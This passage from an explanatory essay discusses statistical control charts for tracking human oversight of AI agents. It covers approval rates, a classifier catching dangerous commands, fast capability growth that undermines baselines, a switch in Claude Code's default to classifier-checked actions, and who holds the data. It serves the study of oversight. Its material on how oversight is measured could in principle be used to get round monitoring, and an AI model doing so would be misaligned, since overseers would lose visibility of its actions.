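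Even a good catch rate doesn't show how much human control is desirable. In Anthropic's test, an automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. Replacing the human check with that classifier would make dangerous commands less likely to run but would also lower Basir's measure of human involvement. Safety and human control can move in opposite directions, so an office that cares about both needs a chart for each.

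### Keeping up with AI

These charts also need to detect shifts quickly because AI changes fast. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, measures progress by how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. In November 2026, it reported that this task length was doubling about every 3.6 months. The standard CUSUM needs 38 monthly readings to detect a shift of half a standard deviation. If the trend continued over those 38 months, the task length would double more than ten times, growing to about 1,500 times its starting value.

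Collecting a baseline first makes the problem worse. Twenty monthly readings would span five or six doublings, so the first and last would describe people supervising very different systems. Many of these series have also been changing since they began, so they have no in-control period. In June 2026, 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had set up rules that let some commands run without approval, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A 20-week baseline would include a rise of about 20 points.

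Daily readings solve the first problem. A delay of 38 days is about a third of a doubling time, and task lengths would grow by roughly a quarter in that period. The real delay would be somewhat longer, because daily readings resemble each other and follow the working week. Daily charting only works for indicators with many events a day, which AI logs can provide. The week of conversations that Anthropic analysed contained more than 200,000 a day.

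Faster readings still don't create a stable baseline. A target avoids the need for one, as with the catch rate for planted errors. Moon and Boudreaux's minimum levels of human participation could also be targets. The office could instead use a comparison group that changes at the same time. For code review, it could chart the gap in approval between AI-written and human-written code, which would cancel out any general change in how strict reviewers are.

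The product can also change before a series is long enough to use. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began defaulting new Claude Code sessions on several plans to a mode in which an automatic classifier checks actions instead of the user. The earlier approval rate of 97% can't be continued as the same series, because users in the new mode no longer see most of the requests.

Access to data is another obstacle. The public can read code reviews on open software projects, which is how Yu and colleagues obtained theirs, but companies hold most of the other records. Anthropic can follow a whole session in Claude Code, but when customers build their own agents on its models, it can't reliably link separate requests into sessions or see whether a person checks the result later. The customer may know whether someone does, but it sees only its own use. No single company has complete data, and each has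 an interest in what its figures show.

An outside office would therefore need daily counts from both AI developers and their large customers, with written definitions and some way to audit the counts. It would also need notice before a change like the one in August. A random share of sessions could then stay on the old setting for a few weeks, and comparing them with the rest would show how much of any jump came from the new default.
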